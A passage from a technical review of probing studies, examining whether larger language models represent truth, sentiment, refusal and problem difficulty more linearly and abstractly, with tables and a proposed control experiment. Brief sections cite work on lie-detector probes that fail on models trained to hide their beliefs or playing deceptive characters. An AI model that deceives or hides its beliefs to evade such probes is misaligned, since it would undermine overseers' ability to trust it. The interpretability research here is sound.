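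| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The 70B model looks far more abstract than the 13B model when the truth directions come from logistic regression. For directions trained on city statements, the effects rise from 0.13 and 0.19 in the 13B model to 0.55 and 0.99 in the 70B model. But difference-in-means directions from the same statements show no gain, with effects of 0.77 and 0.90 in the 13B model and 0.58 and 0.89 in the 70B model.

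So the 13B model had a direction that carried over from cities to translations and strongly influenced its answers, though logistic regression mostly missed it. Plausibility probably doesn't explain this, because the effects were even larger (0.85 and 0.97) when the training data included negated city statements.

The size of the step probably explains part of the gap between the methods. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it moves the probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. For difference in means, the step is exactly δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. For logistic regression weights at an angle φ to δ, the step has length ‖δ‖ cos φ and moves the activation along δ by only ‖δ‖ cos² φ. If the model's answers depended only on movement along δ, the ratio of the two effects for city statements at 13B, 0.13/0.77 = 0.17, would imply an angle of about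 66 degrees. The ratio at 70B, 0.95, would imply about 13 degrees.

If that is roughly right, the two methods find nearly the same direction in the 70B model but very different ones in the 13B model. The smaller tilt of the logistic regression direction in the 70B model would suggest that truth overlaps less with other features there. This would still be an effect of scale, and useful to know when training probes, but it is a much weaker claim than that a general truth direction appears only in larger models.

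The last row of the table is better evidence for that claim. The values for difference-in-means directions trained on both kinds of number statement rise from 0.26 and 0.53 at 13B to 0.66 and 1.03 at 70B. The two datasets separate in opposite directions in the 13B model, so averaging them cancels most of the difference and leaves a short vector, while in the 70B model they reinforce each other.

"Larger than" statements alone gave stronger effects (0.71 and 0.79) at 13B than those in this row, so adding the opposite statements weakened the intervention, although it made the probe more accurate. If only f⁺ influenced how the model labels translations, cancelling f⁻ should have made no difference, so f⁻ must have influenced the labels too. f⁻ may have been something like plausibility. The difference-in-means direction from the plausibility dataset had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model,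 even though that dataset contains no factual claims.

The comparison may also underestimate the largest model. In the 70B model, patching at the full stop changed the answers for city statements but not for translations, and the interventions used translations. The table omits the 7B model, where finding no truth direction would have been most informative.

### The negation objection

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argued that probes for truth fail in very basic ways. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which are small four-layer neural networks, for the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. After training on other topics, the probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts. Accuracy fell to 37–41% when Levinstein and Herrmann negated the facts, for example by changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

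A score this far below 50% means that the probes often gave a statement and its negation the same label. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the plain versions of the same facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature other than truth, one that correlates with truth in the training data but not in slightly different sentences.

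The features f⁺ and f⁻ explain the original failure well and suggest why the extra training data helped so little. The original datasets contain about 16,000 statements, so the 550 negated ones made up only 3% of the total. In the opening Paris and France example, where close association varied three times as strongly as truth, a difference-in-means probe ranks negated statements correctly only if they make up more than 4/9 of its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were nonlinear and could in principle have learned to treat negated sentences separately, but 550 examples about one topic may not have been enough.

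They also took activations from the last layer and from layers 52 and 56 of 60. Marks and Tegmark used earlier layers, so the results may differ partly because the activations came from different stages of processing. Size alone does not explain the difference, since a 33B model is more than twice as large as the 13B model in which truth directions carried over from numbers to translations.

Marks and Tegmark accept that, because they used simple, uncontroversial statements, they cannot distinguish truth from features such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Better transfer in larger models could therefore reflect a more general representation of what people accept as true, rather than of truth.

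### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, argue that probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones because they mix two directions. A general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both plain and negated statements. A polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones. For statement j in dataset i, they approximate the activation as

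a_ij ≈ μ_i + τ_ij t_G + τ_ij p_i t_P,

where μ_i is the dataset's average activation, τ_ij is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p_i is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. Least squares gives t_G and t_P directly.

According to this equation, the average difference between true and false statements is 2(t_G + t_P) for plain statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. The dot product of these two differences is 4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²). If the scatter around the averages is symmetric, a difference-in-means probe trained on plain statements therefore ranks negated ones better than chance exactly when t_G is longer than t_P. The scale claim can then be tested by measuring whether t_P shrinks relative to t_G as models grow.

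Bürger and colleagues worked mainly with the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA3-8B. The direction t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 in a mix of plain and negated statements. To look for further directions, they removed the differences between topics and averaged the activations for true and false statements separately within each dataset, which leaves mainly the variation related to truth. Two principal components explained over 60% of the remaining variance and closely matched t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. The same two components explained only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations.

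Adding German translations, or statements joined with "and" or "or", did not produce a third important component. But some information about truth remained outside the plane spanned by t_G and t_P. After Bürger and colleagues removed this plane, a probe could still separate true city statements from false ones, although it no longer transferred to other topics. So the model also has features that indicate truth within a single topic, and a probe trained on one topic can easily rely on them.

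The two-dimensional structure also appeared in Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-2-27B. A general truth direction can therefore appear in a model with about 7 billion parameters. This contradicts the strong claim that small models represent only superficial features, but leaves open whether abstract features are stronger in larger models. Bürger and colleagues did not set out to compare model sizes, and they list larger models as a question for future work.

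Their classifier was also 94% accurate on lies that LLaMA3-8B told in role-play. But von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many earlier probes fail on models playing characters with false beliefs. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that performance dropped sharply on models trained to hide what they believe.

### Negation in stronger Llama models

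In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that failures on negated statements come more from the language model than from the probe. They trained probes on plain statements about one topic and tested them on negated statements about the same topic, so the test involved no new facts. They did this for six topics in eight Llama models, using three kinds of linear probe and one nonlinear probe.

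| Model | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. By that standard, the weakest models fail on every topic and the strongest succeeds on every topic. But if the scores in both classes are Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to only about 54% accuracy, even with the best possible threshold. In the two-direction equation, an AUROC above 0.5 means only that t_G has become longer than t_P. A probe can meet this standard and still misclassify many negated statements.

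The low bar also makes the middle of the table hard to interpret. If each topic were an independent coin flip, four or more successes out of six would happen about a third of the time. Six successes would happen once in 64 tries, as would zero, so the two ends of the table are more informative. But the topics are not independent, because they share a model and a sentence structure.

It also explains how Bao and colleagues can disagree with Bürger and colleagues about models of almost the same size. Bürger and colleagues reported that the direction from plain statements did not accurately separate negated ones in LLaMA3-8B, while Bao and colleagues counted successes on four of six topics in Llama-3.1-8B. An AUROC moderately above 0.5 would fit both descriptions. Bao and colleagues argue that the plain and general directions converge as models become more capable, so that probes for strong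 models don't need a separate polarity direction. One could test this by fitting the equation to each of the eight models and reporting the ratio of ‖t_P‖ to ‖t_G‖.

The table does not isolate parameter count either. Llama-3.1-8B has about a billion more parameters than Llama-2-7B and succeeded on four more topics. The 70B base model has 62 billion more parameters than Llama-3.1-8B but succeeded on only one more topic, and further training as an assistant added another without changing the size. Mistral-7B, from a different family, also succeeded on four topics. Bao and colleagues describe the trend as one of general capability, and their results support that better than a trend of size. Still, within Llama-2, where the amount of training text is fixed, the number of successful topics rose from zero at 7 billion parameters to four at 13 billion.

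The choice of layer could account for some of the differences between models. For each model, Bao and colleagues used the layer where the variance between true and false statements was highest relative to the variance within each group. In Llama-2-7B, this relative variance had a clear peak only for Spanish translations, so no layer stood out for the other topics. They used layer 13 of 40 in Llama-2-13B and layer 33 of 80 in the 70B models. The directions for plain and negated city statements in Llama-2-13B align only in later layers, so a probe at a later layer might have transferred better in the smaller models.

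A test on a model with random weights made it unlikely that probes create the truth direction themselves. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on multiple-choice exam questions in Llama-3.1-8B, and on the whole ranked the answers better than probes trained on those questions. This shows considerable abstraction in a model with 8 billion parameters, though Bao and colleagues did not test whether the model uses these directions to produce its answers.

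### How context changes a truth vector

All these studies present a statement mostly on its own. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, asked what happens when relevant text comes before it, such as a fact-checking article or a film's plot summary. They instructed a model to support a statement in one prompt and refute it in another, then took the difference between the two activations just before the model's answer. They signed this difference to point from the false answer to the true one and called it the statement's truth vector. They then measured the angle between the vectors with and without context, and how much their lengths differed.

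In all four models, the two vectors were almost perpendicular in the early layers and became more similar in the middle ones. This change began around layer 9 in the two larger models and around layers 14 to 16 in the two smaller ones. The angle between the vectors did not reach zero in any model.

To test whether the context's content mattered, Adarsh and colleagues compared relevant text with five kinds of irrelevant text, ranging from random characters to contexts that belonged to other statements. They did this on eight datasets, for a total of 40 comparisons per model, all at the final layer. The last two columns show in how many of these comparisons relevant context had a significantly greater effect than irrelevant context.

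| Model | Parameters | Width | Greater change in direction | Greater increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 billion | 2,048 | 7 | 39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2,560 | 4 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 4,096 | 24 | 27 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 12 billion | 5,120 | 27 | 26 |

Relevant context often changed the direction more than irrelevant context did in the larger models, but rarely in the smaller ones. This pattern held after a strict correction for multiple tests, with counts of 1 and 3 for the smaller models and 18 and 21 for the larger ones. Length distinguished relevant from irrelevant context at every size, most consistently in the smallest model. In all four models, context that contradicted what the model had learned changed the direction more than random characters or random words did. With technical legal texts, the direction mostly did not distinguish relevant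 from irrelevant context.

Adarsh and colleagues suggest that wider models have more room to represent different contexts as different directions, while narrower ones have to rely on length. This is possible, but the four models come from four different families, so they differ in much more than width. Even 2,048 dimensions leave plenty of room for a few nearly perpendicular directions, so the explanation works only if the model's many other features crowd the space, which Adarsh and colleagues did not measure.

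These measurements may also have little to do with truth. A statement has the same label with and without context, so swapping its label would reverse both vectors and leave the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths unchanged. The results would therefore be identical if every true statement were labelled false. They describe how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it.

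If these vectors behave like the truth directions in the other studies, the result makes it less clear that one direction works in more contexts in larger models. A probe fitted to statements without context would then become misaligned when a larger model reads relevant text. However, the counts only compare relevant with irrelevant text, so they do not show that the total change in direction is greater in larger models.

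## Probe accuracy and the width of the model

A linear probe trained on LLaMA-2-70B has twice as many weights as one trained on LLaMA-2-7B. The extra weights help a probe fit even meaningless labels, so some of the improvement in probe accuracy in larger models could come from them rather than from how the model represents truth.

### How many labellings a probe can fit

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how this freedom grows. Take p points in N dimensions and consider all 2^p ways of dividing them into two classes. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that a flat boundary through the origin can separate the classes in

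C(p, N) = 2 · Σ (p − 1 choose i), with i running from 0 to N − 1,

of these cases. The points must be in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Random points from a continuous distribution meet this condition with probability one, according to *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021). A probe's threshold counts as one extra dimension.

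The proof adds points one at a time. Take a labelling of the first p points produced by some boundary. If a boundary that produces this labelling can also pass exactly through the new point, shifting it slightly puts that point on either side, so the labelling extends to two new ones. Otherwise it extends to only one. Requiring the boundary to pass through the new point removes one dimension, so C(p, N − 1) of the old labellings extend to two. This gives C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1), and applying the rule repeatedly produces the sum.

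Dividing the formula by 2^p gives the share of labellings that are linearly separable, which equals the chance of getting at most N − 1 heads in p − 1 fair coin flips. For 1,500 points, that means 1,499 flips, with 749.5 heads expected and a standard deviation of 19.4. At width 512, the share is the chance of getting 511 or fewer heads, which is below one in 10^34. It rises to 0.5% at width 700, 50% at 750 and 99.5% at 800. From width 1,500 upwards it is 100%, so every labelling is linearly separable at width 4,096.

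Activations need not be in general position, though. In the toy network of Ravfogel and colleagues, before normalisation, the activations for the four pairings of France and Japan with Paris and Tokyo are the corners of a parallelogram, so they lie in a plane however many dimensions the space has. A probe with a threshold can produce 14 of the 16 labellings of these points, but not the two that separate true pairs from false pairs. If the four points were in general position, it could produce all 16 in a space of three or more dimensions.

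More generally, if all the points lie in a subspace, Cover's formula applies with the dimension of the subspace in place of N, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) explains. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend the result to data made up of several low-dimensional pieces. In the classical theory, most labellings of up to 2N points are separable. Their extension replaces 2N with twice the smallest dimension that any piece spans, regardless of the width of the surrounding space.

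It is unclear which case describes language models. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) recorded activations for scientific abstracts in 11 models. Fewer than 10% of the dimensions often accounted for nearly all the variance, but the activations still varied slightly in the remaining directions, so they spanned the whole space. A probe could use these low-variance directions to fit arbitrary labels, but it would need very large weights, which most probe training methods penalise.

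### Random labels on new examples

A probe that fits random labels perfectly is still expected to do no better than chance on new examples. If a coin flip decides each test statement's label, the label is independent of everything the probe has learned, so any prediction has a 50% chance of being right. On 500 test statements, the expected accuracy is 50% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, whether the width is 512 or 4,096.

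Cover's argument also shows why the fit is uninformative. If the width exceeds the number of training points and all the points, including the next one, are in general position, a boundary that separates the training points can always pass through the next point. So some probes with perfect training scores will classify a new statement as true and others as false.

A study that reports only training accuracy can therefore find larger models more linear just because they are wider. Held-out accuracy doesn't have this problem, provided the experimenters don't use the test data to choose the layer. If they do, deeper models give them more layers to pick from. With random labels and independent scores at each layer, the best of 32 layers would average 54.6% and the best of 80 layers 55.4%, a difference too small to explain much.

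Marks and Tegmark tested their truth probes on topics that the probes had not been trained on. Accuracy on those topics rose with model size, which the counting theorem alone cannot explain.

### How width can still change a held-out score

With few training examples, extra width tends to lower held-out accuracy. Suppose the class averages are a distance ‖u‖ apart and the activations scatter by σ in each of d dimensions. A difference-in-means direction estimated from n examples per class then has a cosine with the true direction of about

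α ≈ 1/√(1 + 2dσ²/(n‖u‖²)).

Suppose ‖u‖/2σ = 2, so that a perfect direction has an error of about 2%. Substituting this α into the error formula of Yang and colleagues then gives, with 100 examples per class, an error of 6% at width 512 and 21% at width 4,096. With 5,000 per class, the error is below 3% at both widths. Overfitting therefore works against the reported trend, and small datasets may understate how linearly the larger models represent concepts.

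The penalty should be smaller in real models, whose activations vary mostly along a few directions. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) trained probes on nine language tasks using only the leading principal components of Pythia's activations. The best number of components depended on dataset size and was lower when some labels were wrong. The results did not differ systematically between the models with 70 million and 410 million parameters.

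When labels are plentiful, extra weights don't seem to help much either. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports results for truth probes trained with a million labels on 13 base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3 families. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network lowered the AUROC by 0.001 to 0.004 on average, although the largest of these networks had over 250 times as many weights as the linear probe. This is evidence against the idea that truth probes succeed in larger models because the probes have more weights to fit. But a wider activation can also contain more information, and adding weights to the probe does not test that.

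Some of that information could be superficial. A linear probe cannot read a label that depends on a combination of words unless the network has computed that combination. A wide network computes many combinations, even if its weights are random, and some of them will happen to correlate with the label. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) warns that a probe can succeed when the network has expanded its input into many nonlinear features, and the concept is only one of many things that can be read from them. For example, if the false statements in a dataset mostly paired European cities with Asian countries, a combination of two continents would predict the label in both the training and test data, and the probe would score well on the test data even if the model did not represent truth.

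A wider model could also keep concepts more separate. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions are only nearly perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. This causes interference, because each active feature slightly changes the scores of the others. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.044 at width 512 and 0.016 at width 4,096.

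Suppose a concept adds 1 to a probe's score, and 100 other active features each add or subtract 1/√d, where d is the model's width. Their combined interference has a standard deviation of √(100/d). With the threshold at 0.5, the probe is wrong about 13% of the time at width 512 and less than 0.1% of the time at width 4,096.

This would be an advantage of larger models, and it would carry over to held-out examples and new topics. But this advantage would not make the concept more abstract, because σ in Yang and colleagues' formula would fall while α stayed the same. The example assumes that the number of active features stays fixed, but a wider model may learn more features and use up some of the extra width.

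Probe scores alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* studied one family of encoders (networks that turn an input into activations) and found that the larger encoders had more decodable factors, but that those factors accounted for a smaller share of the encoders' variance. Either reduced interference or a richer expansion of the input could produce this result. Superposition can also make a linear probe fail even when every factor has its own direction, so a low score in a narrow model does not prove that the model represents the concept nonlinearly.

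### Controls for what the probe can do by itself

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. With properly separated test data, the score should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the procedure is leaking information, for example through duplicates shared between the training and test sets. But a probe can't improve its score on this control by memorising words that recur.

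*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) presents a stricter test for such memorisation. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, an earlier language model, with probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, every distinct word received a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared. Most words in the test text also occurred in the training text, so a probe could score well above chance by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

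A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% accurate on the random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A neural probe with one hidden layer was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but reached 92.8% on the random tags, which reduced selectivity to 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6%, while it was still 97.2% accurate on the real task. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, since a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions.

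Hewitt and Liang also compared two layers of ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have scored higher only because it made the identity of each word easier to read. A large model could outscore a small one for the same reason. A comparable control for statements about cities would give all statements about the same city the same random label. One could then check whether probe accuracy on these labels rises with model size.

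Random labels cannot reveal whether the real label correlates with superficial features of the text. Braun (2026) encountered this problem in *Excess Separability* with probes meant to detect whether a benchmark was in a model's training data. Many datasets for this task separate old texts from new ones, and Braun cites work by Das and colleagues in which classifiers that never queried the model distinguished the two groups well. A probe on the model's activations can use the same differences in topic and style. Braun therefore requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the texts.

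Subtracting such a baseline adds uncertainty, because the baseline is also an estimate. One of Braun's results had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the correction. A small difference in selectivity between two model sizes would need the same caution.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, combined several of these controls in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to detect, for example, whether a person in a story acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. In all five models, these probes did better than probes trained on shuffled labels, which stayed near chance. They also beat a classifier based only on how often words occurred in the story at most layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Yu and colleagues do not report the same for the 1B and 1.5B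 models, where the probes may be detecting little more than vocabulary. This trend is weak because it rests on only five models from three developers, but it is better evidence about size than an increase in raw accuracy would be.

Another control in the same study projected the activations onto 64 random dimensions, which gives every probe the same number of weights. Probes on the full activations generally did better. This doesn't show whether the missing dimensions contained relevant information or only gave the probe more freedom. The comparison can also be unfair to wide models. If the scatter is equal in all directions, projecting from d to m random dimensions multiplies the separation between the classes, relative to their scatter, by √(m/d). For 64 dimensions, this factor is 1/4 at width 1,024 and 1/8 at width 4,096. Using the leading principal components avoids this reduction but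 may discard a concept that accounts for little of the variance.

Testing a probe on a new domain is a stronger control because memorising training items doesn't help when those items don't appear there. A cue shared by both domains can still help the probe, so the new domain should be one where the suspected cue points the other way, as plausibility does in negated statements.

### Random weights and equal widths

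One can also hold the width fixed and remove the training. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on 70% of a dataset about which classes animals belong to. On the remaining 30%, the AUROC was 0.50 for both logistic regression and a support vector machine, 0.52 for a small neural network and 0.58 for difference in means. With the model's trained weights, all four probes reached 1.0.

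Both versions have the same width and depth, and the probes were given the same statements. Width therefore doesn't make the truth of these statements readable without training. The test covers only one topic and one layer, and it cannot rule out that the probes rely on superficial cues that training makes readable. A trained model might, for example, make it easy to detect that "salmon" and "fish" often occur together.

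Comparing two trained models of equal width tests abstraction more directly. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, but truth probes transferred from plain to negated statements on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B and on four in Llama-3.1-8B. They also transferred on four topics in Mistral-7B, which has the same width. Llama-2-13B is a quarter wider but did no better than Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B.

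Width cannot explain a difference between models of the same width. The training data and procedure are more likely causes, although the comparison does not isolate either. The counts are crude, and they don't show that width is irrelevant, because a wider model might still do better after identical training.

### Topics that separate perfectly

Saglam and colleagues gave 11 models abstracts from six fields, such as physics and computer science, and tested whether a linear boundary could separate each of the 15 pairs of fields without error. Within each model family, larger models separated the fields better. The researchers attribute this to width, because they consider spaces with more dimensions better suited to capturing complex semantic structure.

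| Model | Width | Parameters | Average accuracy at best layer | Perfectly separated pairs, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 124 million | 96.7% | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 355 million | 97.5% | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 774 million | 98.2% | 5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1.5 billion | 98.7% | 8 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 2,304 | 2 billion | 99.7% | 13 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3,072 | 3 billion | 99.8% | 14 |
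| Gemma 2-9B | 3,584 | 9 billion | 99.8% | 14 |
| GPT-J | 4,096 | 6 billion | 99.9% | 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 7 billion | 99.8% | 14 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4,096 | 8 billion | 100% | 15 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 5,120 | 24 billion | 100% | 15 |

The number of separated pairs never falls as width increases. It follows width more closely than parameter count, since Llama 3.2-3B separates as many pairs as the wider Gemma 2-9B with a third of its parameters. The three models of width 4,096 have nearly the same scores even though EleutherAI released GPT-J in 2021 and Meta released Llama 3.1-8B in 2024.

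The relationship between probe accuracy and model width does not establish its cause. Saglam and colleagues used a support vector machine that tolerates practically no errors, and they describe no held-out test for these pairs. The scores therefore measure how well a boundary fits the data used to find it, and extra dimensions help most with that kind of fit. They recognised part of this problem and dropped two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts each, because a set with fewer points than dimensions is trivially separable.

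The remaining pairs contain between about 31,000 and 40,000 abstracts, or at least six per dimension in the widest model. At that ratio, random labellings would almost never be separable, so the probes must be using real differences between the fields. But the smallest model's probes already classify 96.7% of abstracts correctly on average. The count rises from 0 to 15 because of the other 3.3%, or about 1,300 abstracts in a pair of 40,000. A boundary with several thousand more weights can correct many of these errors even if the model represents the topic no better.

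Computer science and electrical engineering are the clearest case. A paper on control systems could reasonably appear in either field. If some labels reflect arbitrary choices by the papers' authors, a general concept of the field should not reproduce every label. Yet Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral Small 3 separated the two fields perfectly. When Saglam and colleagues masked the rarest words in the abstracts, this separation disappeared at a masking threshold of 10%, while most other pairs remained highly separable up to 50–60%.

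The study does not test or refute the explanation based on width, because more room for concepts could produce the same table. A good first step would be to train each boundary on half of the abstracts and test it on the other half.

### Adding dimensions without adding knowledge

To distinguish between extra fitting, reduced interference and abstraction, an experiment would have to change the width of the activations without changing what the model has learned. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B suit this because they differ in width (1,024 and 2,048) but not in depth or training text. The experimenters would record activations from both models for the same statements, using only facts that both models can reproduce. They would then create a third set by appending 1,024 random nonlinear functions of the smaller model's activations to the originals. This padded set would be as wide as the larger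 model's activations but contain no more information than the smaller model's.

The experimenters would train probes on each set, using the same number of examples, and test them on held-out statements, new topics and negations. They would repeat the training and tests with random labels for each statement, random labels for each recurring name, and untrained copies of both models. A classifier based only on the words would provide the surface baseline.

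If padding raises the narrow model's probe accuracy to the wide model's, extra dimensions are enough to explain the difference. If it doesn't, the cosines between the truth directions for different topics can help explain it. Higher cosines in the wide model would point to abstraction. If the cosines are equal in both models but the classes are further apart relative to their scatter in the wide one, that would point to less interference.

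The padding test needs no new training, so it could also be run on LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, whose counts on negation were zero and four topics. Padding the 7B model's activations from 4,096 to 5,120 dimensions would show whether the extra width can explain any of those four.

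## Sentiment, refusal and other concepts

If larger models represent concepts in general more linearly and abstractly, the trend should also appear for concepts other than truth. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, harmful requests, problem difficulty and whether a prompt is a test. Many of these researchers mainly wanted to know whether a direction exists, so their experiments often provide little evidence about the effect of model size.

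### Sentiment

In an early study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small, which has 85 million parameters by their count, and in Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion. They put adjectives such as "fantastic" or "dreadful" into template film reviews and applied five methods to the activations at those adjectives. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions from logistic regression and difference in means had a cosine similarity of 0.99, and those from the two least similar methods had one of 0.73. But for truth in LLaMA-2-13B, logistic regression and difference in means seem to find very different directions. Sentiment may be easier to isolate, but single adjectives in a fixed template also leave few other features for a method to pick up.

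GPT-2 small represented the effect of negation as well as the tone of individual words. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the activations at "fail" and "doubt" were negative along the sentiment direction in the first layers and became positive later. Across 27 examples of negation, the sign changed between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method. So even a model with 85 million parameters can represent the combined meaning of a word and its negation along one direction.

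Tigges and colleagues tested whether sentiment directions found on template reviews also work on real reviews in Pythia-1.4B. They paired positive texts with negative ones, swapped only the part of the activation along the direction, and counted how often this reversed the model's verdict. A direction optimised for such swaps reversed all the verdicts on template reviews and 53.5% of those on real reviews. The difference-in-means direction reversed 82% on template reviews and 17% on real ones, and a random direction reversed less than 1%. The sentiment direction therefore also affects verdicts on natural text, but swapping it at a single layer often doesn't reverse them.

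None of this shows how transfer depends on size, because Tigges and colleagues chose the smallest model that could do each task. Their only hint of a trend is that a direction computed from English adjectives gave plausible values for the opening of *Harry Potter* in French, which they report seeing in no model smaller than Pythia-2.8B. However, one of their figures shows a similar pattern in Pythia-1.4B, they gave no score for it, and none of their models was good at French.

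In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained twelve kinds of classifier to detect sentiment in film reviews from the activations of Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Accuracy reached about 90% in the middle layers at every size, and the best classifiers were two linear ones and a nonlinear support vector machine. Favourable and unfavourable reviews are about as easy to separate in the smallest model as in the largest, and a linear classifier is enough in both. Di Palma and colleagues conclude that representations improve with size, but on this measure any improvement is small. They tested each classifier on reviews from the same dataset as its training examples, so the scores don't measure transfer to other datasets.

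A concept can also have a common direction that accounts for only a small part of the difference between two texts. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) created positive and negative versions of 221 events in four tones, such as formal and casual, and for four audiences, such as specialists and children. They subtracted each negative text's activation from that of its positive counterpart. In a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model, the average difference for new events had a cosine of 0.95 to 0.98 with the direction from the training events. But this direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference (an angle of 57 to 66 degrees).

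Both figures can be right because averaging removes whatever varies between events. If a fifth of each difference's squared length were shared and the rest were unrelated from one event to the next, an average over the 33 test events would have a cosine of 0.94 with the shared direction. In the actual models the remainder was not all noise, since Du and colleagues could use it to identify the tone or audience better than with shuffled labels. A study of model size would therefore have to report both how closely the averages align and how much of the individual differences the common direction explains.

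### Harmful requests and refusal

Saglam and colleagues, who found that larger models separate scientific fields better, also recorded final-layer activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The two groups of activations formed well-separated clusters in all the chat models they tested. In Llama 3.1-8B, a six-layer neural network trained on these activations distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98. But they did not break the separation down by model size, and studies that do are hard to find.

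Such a study would need harder examples than the usual ones. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested difference-in-means directions on a widely used set of harmful and harmless instructions, and the AUROC was close to 1. But a classifier that used only how often each word appeared in an instruction reached 0.993, and instruction length alone gave 0.80. Probe scores this high leave little room for a larger model to do better. They are also weak evidence that the model has a general concept of harm, because word counts work about as well.

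Recognising that a request is harmful differs from preparing to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares activations at the end of the user's instruction with those at the end of the fixed text that follows it in the chat format. It finds that the clusters for harmfulness and refusal are not always strongly correlated. A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests could therefore be detecting either concept, and a trend with model size in one may not hold for the other. Intervening on refusal directions changes how often a model refuses, so these directions do affect its output.

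Some evidence suggests that refusal is abstract across languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models consistently learn one refusal direction for all the languages in the study. But at the layer this direction came from, the models separated harmful from harmless prompts poorly in many languages. If a larger model improved only this separation, a probe would work better in more languages even though the refusal direction was no more abstract.

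### The difficulty of a problem

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, made a much larger comparison of 60 models from families including Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. They trained linear probes to predict a problem's difficulty from the model's activations just before it begins its answer. The difficulty ratings are based on how well people did for problems from the AMC mathematics contests and Codeforces, a programming contest site, and on how well language models did for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

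The score is the rank correlation ρ, which is 1 if the probe puts the problems in exactly the same order as the ratings. To measure the effect of size, Lugoloobi and Russell fitted

1 − ρ = C·N^(−γ),

where N is the parameter count, C is a constant and γ measures how quickly the gap to a perfect score closes. The last column below follows from γ.

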